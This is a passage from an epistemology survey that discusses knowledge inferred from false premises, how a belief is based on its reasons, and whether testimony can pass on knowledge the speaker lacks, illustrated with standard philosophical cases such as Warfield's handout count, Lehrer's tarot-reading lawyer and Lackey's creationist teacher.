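| 100 | 53 | 52 | 48–58 | Yes |
| 53 | 53 | 52 | 48–58 | No |
| 100 | 99 | 98 | 94–104 | No |

In every row, the premise is off by one person and the conclusion is true, but only the lecturer in the top row seems to know the conclusion. The difference is how much room the conclusion leaves for error. The falsity of the premise and the size of the error don't explain it, because they are the same in every row.

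Gettier's cases leave no such room. In a simple example from Pritchard, a detective called Chandler has strong evidence that Jones is the murderer. Jones has blood type O, so Chandler infers that the murderer does too. Jones is innocent, but the real murderer happens to be type O. Chandler's evidence about Jones had no bearing on the murderer's blood type, which could easily have been different. By contrast, the lecturer got 53 by counting the very people in the room who make his conclusion true.

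The room for error doesn't have to be numerical. In another of Warfield's cases, a man hears on the news that the President is speaking in Utah and infers that he isn't at that morning's talks in Brussels. The President is actually just over the state line in Nevada, speaking to an audience in Utah. The premise is wrong by a few yards, but Brussels is thousands of miles away, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

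### Accepting knowledge from falsehood

Philosophers who take these cases at face value say that people can have *knowledge from falsehood* and that counter-closure is false. They must then explain why the lecturer knows and Chandler does not.

Warfield's own explanation was that the lecturer's inference puts him on a stable path to the truth even though its premise is false. Pritchard reads this as an early appeal to safety. Inferring something from a falsehood usually produces a belief that could easily have been false, which is why counter-closure looks right, but the handout case is an exception.

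Pritchard argues that safety is not the whole explanation. Thom's job is to record the temperature of an industrial oven. He reads it in Celsius from a digital thermometer, converts the reading to Fahrenheit and writes down which ten-degree band it falls in. The thermometer is broken and its readings are random. But somebody who needs the chart to be right is secretly watching, and each time Thom takes a reading, this person adjusts the oven to a temperature well within the band Thom is about to write down. Thom infers true beliefs from false ones, and the beliefs he infers are perfectly safe. He still doesn't seem to know the temperature, since the oven is being adjusted to match his chart.

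According to Pritchard, a belief's safety must be due in large part to the believer's own ability. Thom's belief is safe entirely because of his hidden helper. The lecturer's is safe because he counted carefully and has good sense about what he can infer from a count. Pritchard says we take the lecturer to be someone who would not have drawn the conclusion if the numbers had been close.

Klein calls beliefs like the lecturer's "useful falsehoods". On his account, which Ball and Blome-Tillmann quote in full, the false belief must be justified and must play an essential part in causing the conclusion. It must also entail a truth that justifies the conclusion, and whatever supports the false belief must support that truth too. "There are 53 people here" entails "there are fewer than 60 people here", which is true, is supported by the count, and is a good reason to think that 100 handouts are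 enough. The lecturer needn't have thought of it. Klein calls the route through this truth "the path not taken" and says that because it exists, the lecturer can know his conclusion by the path he did take. As Alves notes, this makes Klein more cautious than Warfield, because Klein treats the falsehood as essential only to causing the belief and holds that the truth justifies it.

These conditions may be too easy to meet. Warfield describes someone who sees a toy dog in a yard, takes it for a real one and concludes that there is an animal in the yard. The conclusion is true, but only because a squirrel is hiding behind some brush. This is a Gettier case, and the person doesn't know that there is an animal in the yard. Yet "there is a dog in the yard" entails "there is a dog or a squirrel in the yard", which is true, and what the person sees seems to support both claims. Warfield used the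 example against philosophers who deny that knowledge can be inferred from a falsehood, but it is also a problem for Klein. Klein can reply that the claim about a dog or a squirrel can't give the person knowledge, because anyone who learned that the dog was a toy would lose all reason to believe it. That seems right, but it raises the question of what reasons the lecturer would have left if he learned that there were not 53 people.

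Federico Luzzi also accepts Warfield's cases, and in *Inferential Knowledge from Falsehood* (2019) he defends them against Montminy and another critic, Ian Schnee. In earlier work he had proposed replacing counter-closure with a weaker rule that allows premises to be false or unknown as long as the person does not hold them irresponsibly. The lecturer satisfies this rule because he counted carefully, but Smith satisfies it too, so the rule alone can't distinguish them.

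### Premises that are true by luck

If a false premise can give someone knowledge, perhaps a premise that is true only by luck can too. This possibility has led to a dispute between Luzzi and Branden Fitelson, who thought he had found an especially strong case of knowledge from falsehood.

In Fitelson's case (2010), a man has a meeting at 7 pm. He usually checks the time on a clock tower outside his window, but at 2:56 a passing truck blocks his view. A minute later he looks at his watch, which is a minute slow and reads 2:56. He concludes, falsely, that it is exactly 2:56, and infers from this, correctly, that he is not late. If the truck hadn't been there, he would have looked at the tower at 2:56 and believed, truly, that it was 2:56. But the tower clock had been stuck at 2:56 for some time, so Fitelson says that he wouldn't have known that he wasn't late. If he does know this when he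 relies on his watch, it is partly *because* his premise is false.

Luzzi replies that anyone who accepts knowledge from falsehood should also accept knowledge from a premise that is true by luck. If someone can know a conclusion inferred from a false premise, it is hard to see why they could not know one inferred from a premise that is true but could easily have been false. In his example, Ingrid hears the television and concludes that her flatmate Humphrey is in the lounge, and therefore in the house. Humphrey is in the lounge, but only by luck, because he leaves the room whenever football is on. It is the World Cup, and Ingrid happens to listen during the one minute of the day when no channel is showing football. But Humphrey is also agoraphobic and hardly ever leaves the house. Luzzi thinks that Ingrid knows he is in the house, although she doesn't know he is in the lounge.

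This puts Fitelson in a dilemma. If Ingrid knows, the man who looks at the stopped clock apparently knows too, since at 2:56 he is in no danger of being late for a meeting at seven. His knowledge then doesn't depend on the falsity of his premise. Fitelson could answer that a stopped clock doesn't connect a belief to the facts in the right way. But a false belief has no fact to be connected to, so this answer would rule out all knowledge from falsehood.

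Alves tries to defend Fitelson's example by appealing to defeaters. If the man learned that the clock had stopped, he could no longer rely on it. Luzzi had said that a further truth would undo this, for instance that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago and it isn't night. Alves answers that this would give the man a new reason for his belief and leave the old one useless. He says the same about Ingrid, who would have a new reason to think Humphrey was at home if she learned that he was agoraphobic. On this view neither the man nor Ingrid knows, and Fitelson's example stands.

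Alves is persuasive about the clock, since someone who looked at it at 7:30 would have reasoned in the same way and been wrong. He also has to say that Ingrid doesn't know that Humphrey is at home, which is less clear. And he needs an account of defeaters on which the lecturer's false premise does no harm. He admits that Klein's original theory does not provide one, and refers to a later theory by Claudio de Almeida without explaining how it would treat the two kinds of case differently.

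### Knowledge despite falsehood

Defenders of counter-closure mostly agree that the lecturer knows his conclusion, but they deny that his knowledge is based solely on deduction from the false premise. In their view, this is *knowledge despite falsehood*, and it rests on something true.

Montminy begins by separating what explains why someone holds a belief from what explains why it is knowledge. Suppose a woman believes, because the odds were so long, that her lottery ticket has lost, and she later hears the result. Hearing the result gives her knowledge, but she originally formed the belief because of the odds. Similarly, the professor in Klein's case may have reached his belief about Monday through his belief about Friday but know it because of something else.

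Whether the professor knows about his appointment depends on how one fills in the story. People who misremember such a conversation usually get the day wrong, not the message. If the professor reasonably believes this about himself, his apparent memory supports a true belief that his secretary told him about the appointment on some day, and he would keep that belief if he learned that she hadn't told him on Friday. So he knows about his appointment despite the mistake. If he has no such belief about his memory, then on learning that she hadn't told him on Friday he would have no reason to think she had told him at all, and Montminy concludes that he doesn't know he has an appointment. In neither version does he get knowledge from the falsehood.

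Ball and Blome-Tillmann make a stronger claim about what happens in the lecturer's mind. He knows that the result of his count was 53. From this he forms two beliefs, an explicit one that there are 53 people in the room and a tacit one that there are about 53. The tacit belief is true, and he reaches his conclusion from it and his knowledge that 53 is far less than 100, without relying on the explicit belief.

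They compare him with Bill, who is packing for a trip to Toronto in March, where the average low is −5 degrees Celsius. He misremembers the formula for converting to Fahrenheit, then makes several typing errors on his calculator and gets 18 degrees. He concludes that he needs his winter coat, and he does. The correct figure is 23 degrees, so his premise isn't far off, but he doesn't know that he needs the coat. Without the typing errors, his wrong formula would have given him 49 degrees and he would have left the coat at home. For Ball and Blome-Tillmann, Bill's conclusion really does depend on a false belief. But Pritchard could also deny that Bill knows, since Bill's belief is plainly unsafe, so the case doesn't favour either side.

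Schnee's *There Is No Knowledge from Falsehood* (2015) defends a similar view and applies it to another of Klein's examples, in which a child infers that there will be presents on Christmas morning because Santa Claus will bring them. Hofmann and Kohl agree with Schnee that the child's knowledge comes from a weaker, true belief she also has, which doesn't involve Santa. According to Alves's *Conhecimento a partir de falsidade* (2024), Rodrigo Borges also accepts that people know the conclusions in such cases but denies that their knowledge depends on the false belief.

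Hofmann and Kohl are less happy with the idea that the lecturer believes there are "about 53" people. They think it unclear whether people really have these extra beliefs, or rely on them if they do. They suggest a different argument:

- The result of my count was 53. (True)
- My counts in a room like this are good to within about five. (True)
- Therefore, there are fewer than 100 people here. (True)

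Hofmann and Kohl call this reflective knowledge because both premises concern the lecturer's own method and not the audience. The suggestion fits scientific measurement well, since researchers routinely report a margin of error. It is harder to believe of somebody glancing round a lecture room. Most people know that counts can be slightly out, but it isn't obvious that they reason from this, and Hofmann and Kohl's doubts about "about 53" seem to apply here too.

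Lee, in *Reconsidering the Alleged Cases of Knowledge from Falsehood* (2021), instead supposes for the sake of argument that the inference does not go through without the false premise, and argues that it then could not give anyone knowledge. Lee says that an inference can give knowledge only if it affects how likely its conclusion is to be true, and that even a valid inference with a false premise does not affect this. For example, somebody might reason that phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, exists, and that if it exists then modern chemistry contains some falsehoods. Modern chemistry may well contain some, but nobody could learn this from that argument. Lee doesn't deny that the lecturer knows he has enough handouts, only that he could know it through an inference that depends on a false premise.

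Lee anticipates the objection that this assumes what is in dispute, and replies that the requirement is very plausible and widely accepted. The requirement is plausible, but the claim that a false premise always makes an inference irrelevant to the truth is a problem. Lee points out that inference is reliable only if its premises are true, but the lecturer's inference meets a weaker condition that is enough. He has 100 handouts, so he will reach a true conclusion from any count that is *nearly* right. The phlogiston argument has no comparable margin for error.

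Some philosophers still hold the strict rule without qualification. *A Neo-Russellian Defence of Knowledge as Justified True Belief* (2025) takes from Bertrand Russell the principle that good reasoning from a false premise does not give knowledge, even when the premise is justified. If the lecturer has only his false premise to go on, the principle implies that he doesn't know his conclusion. A defender of the rule must either accept that or identify a better basis for the lecturer's belief.

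### Is the falsehood essential?

The main disagreement is therefore about whether the lecturer's knowledge depends on his false belief. On Montminy's test, a false belief is essential to a person's knowledge of a conclusion if and only if she would no longer know the conclusion without that belief, with everything else unchanged.

Ball and Blome-Tillmann apply much the same test to the handout case. Suppose someone counts the audience fifteen times, gets 52 every time, and tells the lecturer that there are certainly not 53 people in the room. The lecturer would hardly start to worry about his handouts, so by this test his false premise was not essential. Nadia's was essential because she had only her rule about white gills to go on.

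Klein also tests whether a belief is essential by removing it, but he removes it from the chain of causes that actually led to the conclusion. The lecturer thought "53, so I have enough", and without the first thought, this chain would not have led to the second. For Klein, it doesn't matter that he could have reached the same conclusion another way. The test with the fifteen recounts doesn't refute this. It shows that the lecturer would keep his belief after the correction, but he might do so by thinking up a new reason on the spot ("well, it can't be far off"). In that case, his belief was not based on that reason before the correction.

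Some of the opponents disagree less than their labels suggest. They should differ most clearly over a lecturer who has no idea that counts tend to be off by only a little. Montminy's argument implies that he doesn't know he has enough handouts, because learning that there were not 53 people would leave him with no idea how many there were. Klein says that such a person can know. Pritchard accepts knowledge from falsehood, but he credits the original lecturer with knowledge partly because he takes him to be sensitive to how close the numbers are, and this lecturer would not be. So Pritchard seems to need something very like the background belief that Montminy requires, and it is natural to think that a lecturer who has that belief was relying on it all along.

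One of Luzzi's objections to this is that even if the lecturer believes there are about 53 people, he believes it because he believes there are exactly 53, so his knowledge still comes from a falsehood, only less directly. Ball and Blome-Tillmann's later paper, *Inferential Knowledge, Counter Closure, and Cognition*, replies that both beliefs rest separately on the truth that his count came to 53.

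Luzzi then describes a man who makes the inference explicitly. His watch reads 2:58, and he concludes that it is exactly 2:58. He remembers from a logic class that whatever is exactly so is also approximately so, and infers that it is approximately 2:58. The watch is two minutes fast, yet he seems to know the approximate time, which he has deduced from a falsehood. Ball and Blome-Tillmann answer that his belief about the approximate time also rests on what his watch reads, whether or not he notices, and that he would keep this belief if he learned that it was not exactly 2:58. Luzzi complains that this makes people strangely unaware of their own reasoning. In the terms of the first section, the man's stated reason would not be his operative one. This is a real objection but not a decisive one, since people are often wrong about why they believe things.

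Luzzi's most effective example concerns a true premise that the person doesn't use. Suppose that *n* is the smallest number of red balls that must be drawn from a bag, each put back before the next draw, for someone to know that the next ball will be red. Sam draws *n* − 1 balls, all red, and concludes that the next one will be red too. She knows that a colleague drew one red ball from the same bag that morning, but it has slipped her mind. She could easily have reasoned from *n* draws, and would accept at once that there had been that many. But she reasoned from *n* − 1, so she doesn't know that the next ball will be red.

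This is awkward for Montminy, who says only that the lecturer is disposed to believe that there are about 53 people. Sam has a similar disposition, and it doesn't give her knowledge. Ball and Blome-Tillmann accept the verdict about Sam but say that the lecturer's case is different, because he actually reasons from his tacit belief, while Sam doesn't reason from her memory of the earlier draw. They cite research on unconscious reasoning to show that tacit beliefs can play this role. The research makes their account of the lecturer credible, but it doesn't show that he reasoned from "about 53", and Warfield doesn't say whether he did.

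## Believing a truth on bad grounds when good ones are available

Sam had enough evidence to know that the next ball would be red, but she reasoned from only part of it. Other people entirely ignore their good evidence and believe the truth because of a bad argument, a prejudice or a superstition. Ingrid, for example, relied on a superstition about a black cat instead of what she knew about the neighbourhood.

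In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri describes two jurors at the trial of a Mr Mansour, who is guilty. Both have followed the trial closely and have good reason to think him guilty. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Most philosophers say that the proposition that Mansour is guilty is justified for both women, but that only Miss Knowit's belief is justified and only she knows.

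It is not obvious why proper basing should matter. Bondy and Pritchard (2018), in *Propositional epistemic luck, epistemic risk, and epistemic justification*, point out that a properly based belief is no more likely to be true than an improperly based one if the believer has the same good evidence in both cases. They explain the difference by what they call propositional epistemic luck. Miss Not seems lucky that the man who looks suspicious to her is also the man her evidence incriminates. If the evidence had cleared him, Miss Knowit would have changed her mind, but Miss Not would still have thought him guilty because of his looks.

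### Using good reasons badly

Turri argues that a belief can be unjustified even when someone has good reasons for it and believes it because of them. He quotes several epistemologists who say roughly that such a belief is always justified.

He introduces two more jurors, Miss Proper and Miss Improper. Each knows that Mansour had a motive, he had threatened to kill the victim, several eyewitnesses place him at the scene, and his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Miss Proper thinks these facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely, and concludes that he is guilty. Miss Improper draws the same conclusion from the same facts, but she relies on tea leaves to judge that they make his guilt likely. Miss Improper's belief isn't justified, even though it rests on excellent reasons.

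One might object that the tea leaves are a further, bad part of her basis. Turri therefore gives an example with nothing added. Mr Ponens and Mr Lacy both know two things about a basketball team, and both draw the same conclusion:

- If the Spurs play the Pistons, the Spurs will win. (True)
- The Spurs will play the Pistons. (True)
- Therefore, the Spurs will win. (True)

Ponens follows the ordinary rule for "if" statements. Lacy follows a rule that lets him infer anything from any two premises, so he could just as well have concluded that the Spurs would lose. Both men base their beliefs on the same premises and nothing else, but only Ponens is justified.

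The argument on the page is sound, so a person can rely on a sound argument and still have an unjustified belief. Stretching the word "basis" to include the rule a person follows would concede Turri's point, since a rule is a way of using reasons. Turri compares a believer to a carpenter, who can have the finest tools and timber and still build a bad deck. Lord and Sylvan, in *Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)*, similarly argue that believing something for a good reason is an achievement, and more than believing it for a reason that happens to be good. This is close to Sosa's point about the archer, whose shot must hit the target because it was skilful.

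Turri reverses the usual order of explanation. In his view, a proposition is justified for someone *because* she has some way of coming to believe it that would make her belief justified. The proposition that Mansour is guilty is justified for Miss Improper because she could have reasoned as Miss Proper did.

This is harder to accept when the person lacks the ability. Turri imagines Ron, who knows that invading Iran would be catastrophically stupid and that, if it would be, the United States ought not to do it. Ron has listened to so much talk radio that he can't draw the conclusion, yet the conclusion still seems justified for him. Turri suggests that it seems so because we are thinking of what a normal adult could do with Ron's knowledge. But a brilliant logician can be justified in accepting theorems that no normal adult could prove, so Turri has to judge her by her own abilities and Ron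 by other people's. That is a little untidy, although his point about Lacy doesn't depend on it.

### Three accounts of what a belief rests on

All these verdicts assume that there is a fact about which reasons a belief rests on. Philosophers disagree about what that fact is.

On *causal* accounts, a belief rests on a reason if the reason produces or sustains it. Turri defends this view by arguing that reasons make a difference. Suppose you think an eyewitness's testimony is a juror's reason for believing the defendant is guilty, and you then learn that it had no effect on whether she believed this or how strongly. You would conclude that the testimony wasn't her reason.

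The main difficulty is that some causes aren't reasons. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, gets rattled and spills hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't part of his reason for believing that his leg hurts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kevin McCain deals with this by counting only direct causes. The drawback is that when someone reasons in several steps, her conclusion no longer rests on the premises she started from. Turri instead requires the causing to manifest one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of inferring in a certain way, and spilling tea manifests no such trait.

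On Marshall Swain's *counterfactual* account, a belief can also rest on a reason that didn't cause it. Roughly, the reason would have caused the belief if the actual causes had been missing and the person had held the belief anyway. Turri objects that such a reason may have contributed nothing to the belief. A pitcher who sits in the clubhouse while another wins a baseball game contributes nothing to the victory, even if he would have won it in the other's place. Joseph Tolliver objects with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates from it how long each swing takes. She could have worked out the length from the time, so Swain's account seems to imply that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the time, when her belief about the time actually rests on her belief about the length.

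On *doxastic* accounts, a belief rests on whatever the believer takes to be a good reason for it. One worry is that young children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any idea what a good reason is. Another is that people can be wrong about what their beliefs rest on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ezekiel's cult leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel agrees. It would be very strange if, just because of this, his belief that he had eggs for breakfast now rested on his belief in God.

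### The lawyer and the tarot cards

Keith Lehrer published the most disputed test of these accounts in 1971. A lawyer's client has apparently committed seven murders, and everybody believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves it. He sees that the proof works, but he so badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found that it could not have convinced him on its own, and he still believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder only because of the cards.

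Lehrer thought the argument gives the lawyer knowledge. If he was right, and if knowledge must rest on good reasons, then a belief can rest on a reason that doesn't cause it.

On a causal account, the lawyer's belief rests on the cards alone, so he does not know. On Swain's account, it also rests on the argument. If the cards had not caused the belief but the lawyer had held it anyway, his wish to see the case closed could not have been in the way, so the argument would have convinced him. A doxastic account gives the same result, because he takes the argument to be a proof. But a belief can rest on a good reason and still not be knowledge, and Turri lists Swain, Goldman and John Pollock among those who deny that the lawyer knows. Turri also thinks the lawyer doesn't know, but admits that he has no argument for this that doesn't assume what is in dispute.

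Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, defend the lawyer with a simpler case. A cabal of brain scientists has ensured that a lawyer's evidence cannot affect whether she believes her client is innocent. She still reasons skilfully, recognises the evidence as good, and believes that it supports her belief. Bondy and Carter say that she has inferred his innocence from the evidence and that her belief is justified. Unlike Miss Not, she hasn't ignored anything. They challenge defenders of the causal account to explain why it should matter that someone's reasons had no effect if she has made a normal inference.

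A fairly good answer is that if the evidence had proved her client guilty, she would have seen that too and still believed him innocent. She deserves credit for her beliefs about the evidence, but her belief about the client does not depend on them, and it is doubtful that she inferred it in the ordinary sense.

Bondy and Carter say that the belief of Lehrer's lawyer may be unsafe, because he could easily have drawn a different card. They don't claim that he knows his client is innocent. Their argument needs a broad reading of safety. The client could not easily have been guilty of a murder he had nothing to do with, so the belief that he is innocent could not easily have been false. But the cards could easily have given the lawyer a different, false belief. As with Henry and the barns, the verdict depends on which beliefs count as formed in the same way.

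People may also disagree partly because they imagine different lawyers. It is hard to picture someone who follows a proof, accepts every premise and still does not believe the conclusion. A more familiar figure is the man who half accepts the proof and needs the cards to help him admit it. The proof then helps sustain his belief, so on a causal account he can know.

### One good basis and one bad one

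That more familiar lawyer has two bases for his belief. Suppose, similarly, that a juror believes Mansour is guilty both because of the evidence and because he looks suspicious, and that either reason alone would have convinced her. She would still believe it if she lost one of the two reasons.

Such beliefs are a problem for simple tests of what a belief rests on. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes a *dispositional* account, on which a belief rests on a reason if, roughly, the person is disposed to revise it or give it up on losing that reason. This juror would keep her belief if she lost either reason alone, so the test implies that it rests on neither. Causal accounts do better if they allow, as Swain explicitly does, that an effect can have two causes, each sufficient on its own.

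| Account | Lehrer's lawyer | The juror with two bases |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The cards only | Both the evidence and his looks |
| Counterfactual (Swain) | The cards and the argument | Both the evidence and his looks |
| Doxastic | Whatever he takes to be a good reason, including the argument | Whatever she takes to be a good reason |

The doxastic account's answer about the juror is implausible if she is ashamed of her prejudice. She would not call Mansour's looks a good reason, so the account implies that her belief isn't based on them, even if they are what sustains it. Turri describes a case where the account makes the opposite mistake, counting a consideration as a basis for a belief when it isn't one. Martin thinks that water on Mars and the abundance of conditions for life elsewhere are both good evidence of extraterrestrial life, but he is exhausted after months on the academic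 job market, and only the second leads him to believe in it.

If the juror uses the evidence well, her belief seems justified and seems to count as knowledge. By Montminy's test, the prejudice isn't essential, because she would still know without it. She is still a bad juror, because she would have voted to convict even if the evidence had been discredited. Turri suggests that basing may come in degrees, in which case her belief could rest more on one reason than on the other.

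### Reliable beliefs without reasons

*Externalists* deny that a believer needs a good reason she could point to, because they hold that what justifies a belief can lie outside her awareness. On the best-known version, justification depends on whether the process behind the belief is reliable. Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, but they surely know it, and an externalist can say they know it because their memory is reliable.

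The same reply applies to the experienced mushroom picker who recognises a death cap at sight but, when asked how, recites the mistaken rule about white gills. She can still know that it is a death cap, despite her bad argument, if her belief comes from a reliable ability to recognise them. The reply doesn't apply to Miss Not or the lawyer, because neither suspicious looks nor tarot cards are reliable.

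Laurence BonJour objects that reliability can look like luck from the believer's point of view. A supplement to lectures on BonJour gives the example of Samantha, who believes that she is clairvoyant, although she has no reason to think so or to doubt it. She comes to believe that the President is in New York. He is there, despite evidence that he is somewhere else, and we may suppose that her power is reliable. She still seems irresponsible to trust it. An externalist could add the requirement that a justified believer have no good evidence against her belief. But even without the evidence about the President, Samantha would be trusting a power that she has no reason to think she has.

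Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, answers that BonJour wrongly assumes we can easily separate a person's perspective from the psychological processes that produce her beliefs. We tend to imagine an ordinary person who suddenly acquires a strange conviction. Someone who had a reliable power of this kind might see things very differently, and her beliefs might not seem irrational to her. This makes the Samantha case weaker evidence against externalism, though it doesn't show that she knows where the President is.

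An externalist can also grant part of BonJour's position. In a later debate with Sosa, BonJour objected that nothing outside his conscious awareness could count as a reason *for him*. As *Externalism and conditional reasons* notes, they explicitly set knowledge aside, so Samantha could lack a reason for her belief and still know. That is easier to accept in the tiger case than in Samantha's, perhaps because people have a lifetime of experience of their memories turning out right.

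### Finding a good argument later

Someone who believes a truth on bad grounds can keep the belief and change what it rests on. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man who thinks that every great poet is a revolutionary. He knows that Pablo Neruda was a revolutionary, and infers that Neruda was a great poet. He later realises that this is invalid. By then he has another argument:

- All winners of the Nobel Prize in Literature are great poets. (False)
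- Neruda won the Nobel Prize in Literature. (True)
- Therefore, Neruda was a great poet. (True)

He believes the conclusion and the original premises throughout, but his reasons for the conclusion change. The example also shows that changing one's reasons may not fully repair an argument. His new argument is valid, but it replaces an invalid step with a false premise, since many of the prize's winners were novelists.

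The lawyer's case shows that even a perfect argument may not be enough to make a belief well grounded. On a doxastic account, his belief becomes well grounded as soon as he recognises the proof. On a causal account, the proof must also begin to sustain the belief, though it need not have produced it. Ye combines the two ideas in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. She describes Barry, a student who has done exceptionally well in his papers and exams but whose belief that he will get an A comes from hope. On her view, his belief comes to be based on his results only if they cause it, and do so because he believes that they support it.

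Ye's requirement fits Barry's case well. If he looks at his marks, sees that they point to an A, and would now go on expecting one even if he stopped hoping for it, his belief has a good basis. He need not stop hoping, just as the juror with two bases need not lose her prejudice in order to know. But as Lacy's example shows, Barry must also draw the conclusion competently.

People who have good reasons for a true belief may not be able to tell whether they hold it for those reasons or for bad ones. Jonathan Schaffer imagined a "debasing demon" that leaves people's beliefs true and their evidence good but secretly makes the beliefs rest on bad reasons. Even without a demon, someone who finds a good argument for what she already believes can easily overestimate how much her belief depends on it.

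Repairing the grounds of a belief also doesn't make it knowledge retroactively. Suppose Nadia finds the pale sac on one of the stems after she has emptied the pan, and recognises it as a mark of the death cap. If her belief now rests on the sac, she knows that the mushrooms were poisonous, even if she keeps her rule about white gills, but she still didn't know it when she threw them away.

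## Learning a truth from a speaker whose reasons are bad

Suppose Nadia says "Those are poisonous" as she empties the pan, and her brother believes her. She is right, and he has good reason to trust her because she is usually careful about such things. But she is relying on her half-remembered rule about white gills, so she doesn't know that the mushrooms are poisonous. Can he learn from her that they are?

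Hearers must often be in his position without realising it, because people tend to pass on their conclusions and keep their reasons to themselves. Philosophers call anything that one person tells another "testimony". On the *transmission view* of testimony, Nadia's brother can't learn that the mushrooms are poisonous from her, because she has no knowledge to give him. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, divide the traditional view into two claims:

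- Necessity: a hearer knows that P from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows that P.
- Sufficiency: if a speaker knows that P and says so, a hearer who properly trusts her comes to know that P too.

The hearer has been compared to someone who has run up a bill at a bar and has no money. A friend can pay the bill, but not if the friend is broke too.

Robert Audi accepts both claims, though he says only that Sufficiency holds "at least normally", when the hearer has no reason to doubt the speaker or what she says. He is firmer on Necessity, writing that testimony "transmits knowledge but does not, as such, generate it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, however, he thinks testimony can generate *justification*. So Audi can say that Nadia's brother is justified in believing her but doesn't know that what she says is true.

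Tyler Burge also holds that someone who takes a belief from others in the normal way knows it if those others know it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, he argues that an intelligible statement normally comes from a rational source, and that reason is a guide to truth. A hearer is therefore entitled to accept what she understands someone to be presenting as true, unless she has grounds for doubt.

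Many defenders of Necessity compare testimony to memory. If a man didn't know last week where he had parked, he can't know it today just by remembering what he thought last week. Memory preserves knowledge over time, and testimony seems to do the same between people. But Jennifer Lackey has argued that memory can also produce new knowledge, which weakens the comparison. Suppose a woman sees a fox while she has good but misleading evidence that her eyesight is failing. If she learns the next day that her eyes are fine, she arguably knows from memory that there was a fox, though she didn't know it when she saw it.

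### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Lackey's best-known case against Necessity concerns Mrs Smith, who teaches at a Catholic elementary school. The school requires its teachers to cover evolution and to keep their opinions to themselves. Mrs Smith is a devout creationist, but she studies reliable sources, prepares accurate notes and teaches from them. Her pupils believe what she tells them.

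Mrs Smith doesn't know that evolution occurred, because she doesn't believe it, but it seems that her pupils can know it. Lackey describes a similar case in which a doctor, grieving over his child's diagnosis of autism, stops believing that vaccines and autism are unconnected. When a patient asks, he still tells her that there is no connection, because he sees that the evidence supports this and thinks he has a duty to say so.

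Audi denies that the pupils know, because they are taking the word of someone who will deceive them whenever her job requires it. This is a reasonable worry if the school might easily have told her to teach something false. But then it applies equally to a teacher who believes in evolution and would obediently teach whatever was on the syllabus. The threat to the pupils' knowledge therefore comes from the teacher's obedience, not her private disbelief.

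A better reply is that the knowledge comes from the biologists behind the curriculum, whose work Mrs Smith read. They know that evolution occurred, and she passes their knowledge on without sharing it. One can also say that the school board is the real speaker and that she only relays what it says. Lackey (1999), in *Testimonial Knowledge and Transmission*, distinguishes the thesis that every speaker in a chain must have the knowledge from the weaker thesis that at least the first must have it. Mrs Smith is a counterexample only to the stronger thesis.

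Peter Graham changed the story to challenge the weaker claim. Mr Jones, another creationist who has to teach evolution, has a sophisticated understanding of fossils. On a field trip he finds one, works out what evolutionary theory implies about it, and tells his pupils that this extinct creature lived on that spot millions of years ago. He doesn't believe this, because he thinks the earth is much younger. Nobody has seen this fossil before, so if the children know what he told them, they are the first to know it.

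Burge answers that the knowledge is spread among the people in the chain. Others know what fossils of this kind show, and Jones knows how to apply their work to this one. That seems true, but it is a large concession, since nobody in the chain knew what the children learned, and together they had only what someone would need in order to know it.

Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, go further and replace Jones with a team of first-rate scientists who make a discovery that conflicts with their religion, publish it, and privately suspend judgment. These scientists don't depend on anyone else's expertise in the way Jones does. The most natural defence here is Stephen Wright's. He says that the speaker passes her justification to the hearer, and can do so even if she doesn't hold the belief it supports. The scientists have propositional justification for their finding, and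 they report it *because* of that justification. Wright's view explains all of these cases, but it requires the speaker to have good grounds and speak on the basis of them, rather than to know.

### A speaker who is right by luck

Wishful thinking gives a speaker no such grounds. Sanford Goldberg describes Ralph, a New York Yankees fan who can't bear to accept a loss. Ralph tells people about the wins that newspapers report, but when they report a defeat, he ignores them and still says that the Yankees won.

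In a simpler version, Ralph hasn't seen a newspaper. He tells a colleague that the Yankees won last night because he can't face the thought that they lost, and they did win. The colleague has always found Ralph truthful and doesn't know about this weakness. The colleague is justified in believing that the Yankees won, but he doesn't know it, because Ralph would have told him the same thing if they had lost.

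Necessity gives the right answer here, but so would any account that rules out beliefs that are true by luck. To tell these explanations apart, we need a case where the speaker is right by luck and the hearer is right but not by luck. *Testimony, Testimonial Belief, and Safety* (Pelling 2013) describes one. Farmer Fred, who worries constantly about trespassers, hears a rustle in the bushes and jumps to the conclusion that it is Randy. "Randy, you're trespassing on my land," he shouts. The rustle could easily have been an animal, but it was Randy, who hears the shout and believes it. Fred's land extends much further than his voice carries, so Randy could not have heard him without being on it. Randy's belief therefore seems *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have been false, even though Fred's statement easily could have been.

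Madison (2020), in *On the Possibility of Knowledge through Unsafe Testimony*, replies that Randy's belief is safe only because of where the two men are standing and how loudly Fred shouts. If we count these facts as part of the belief's basis, it doesn't rest on Fred's word alone. If we leave them out, the belief isn't safe, because Fred might have shouted the same words near the edge of his property to somebody just outside it.

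This reply saves the principle that nobody can get a safe belief *solely* from unsafe testimony, but its strict standard for "solely" may rule out purely testimonial knowledge altogether. Madison accepts that no statement can guarantee by itself that a hearer's belief is safe, since safety always depends partly on the surroundings. He recommends a looser standard, but on that standard the principle is false, since a hearer's other information can easily make up for a speaker's carelessness.

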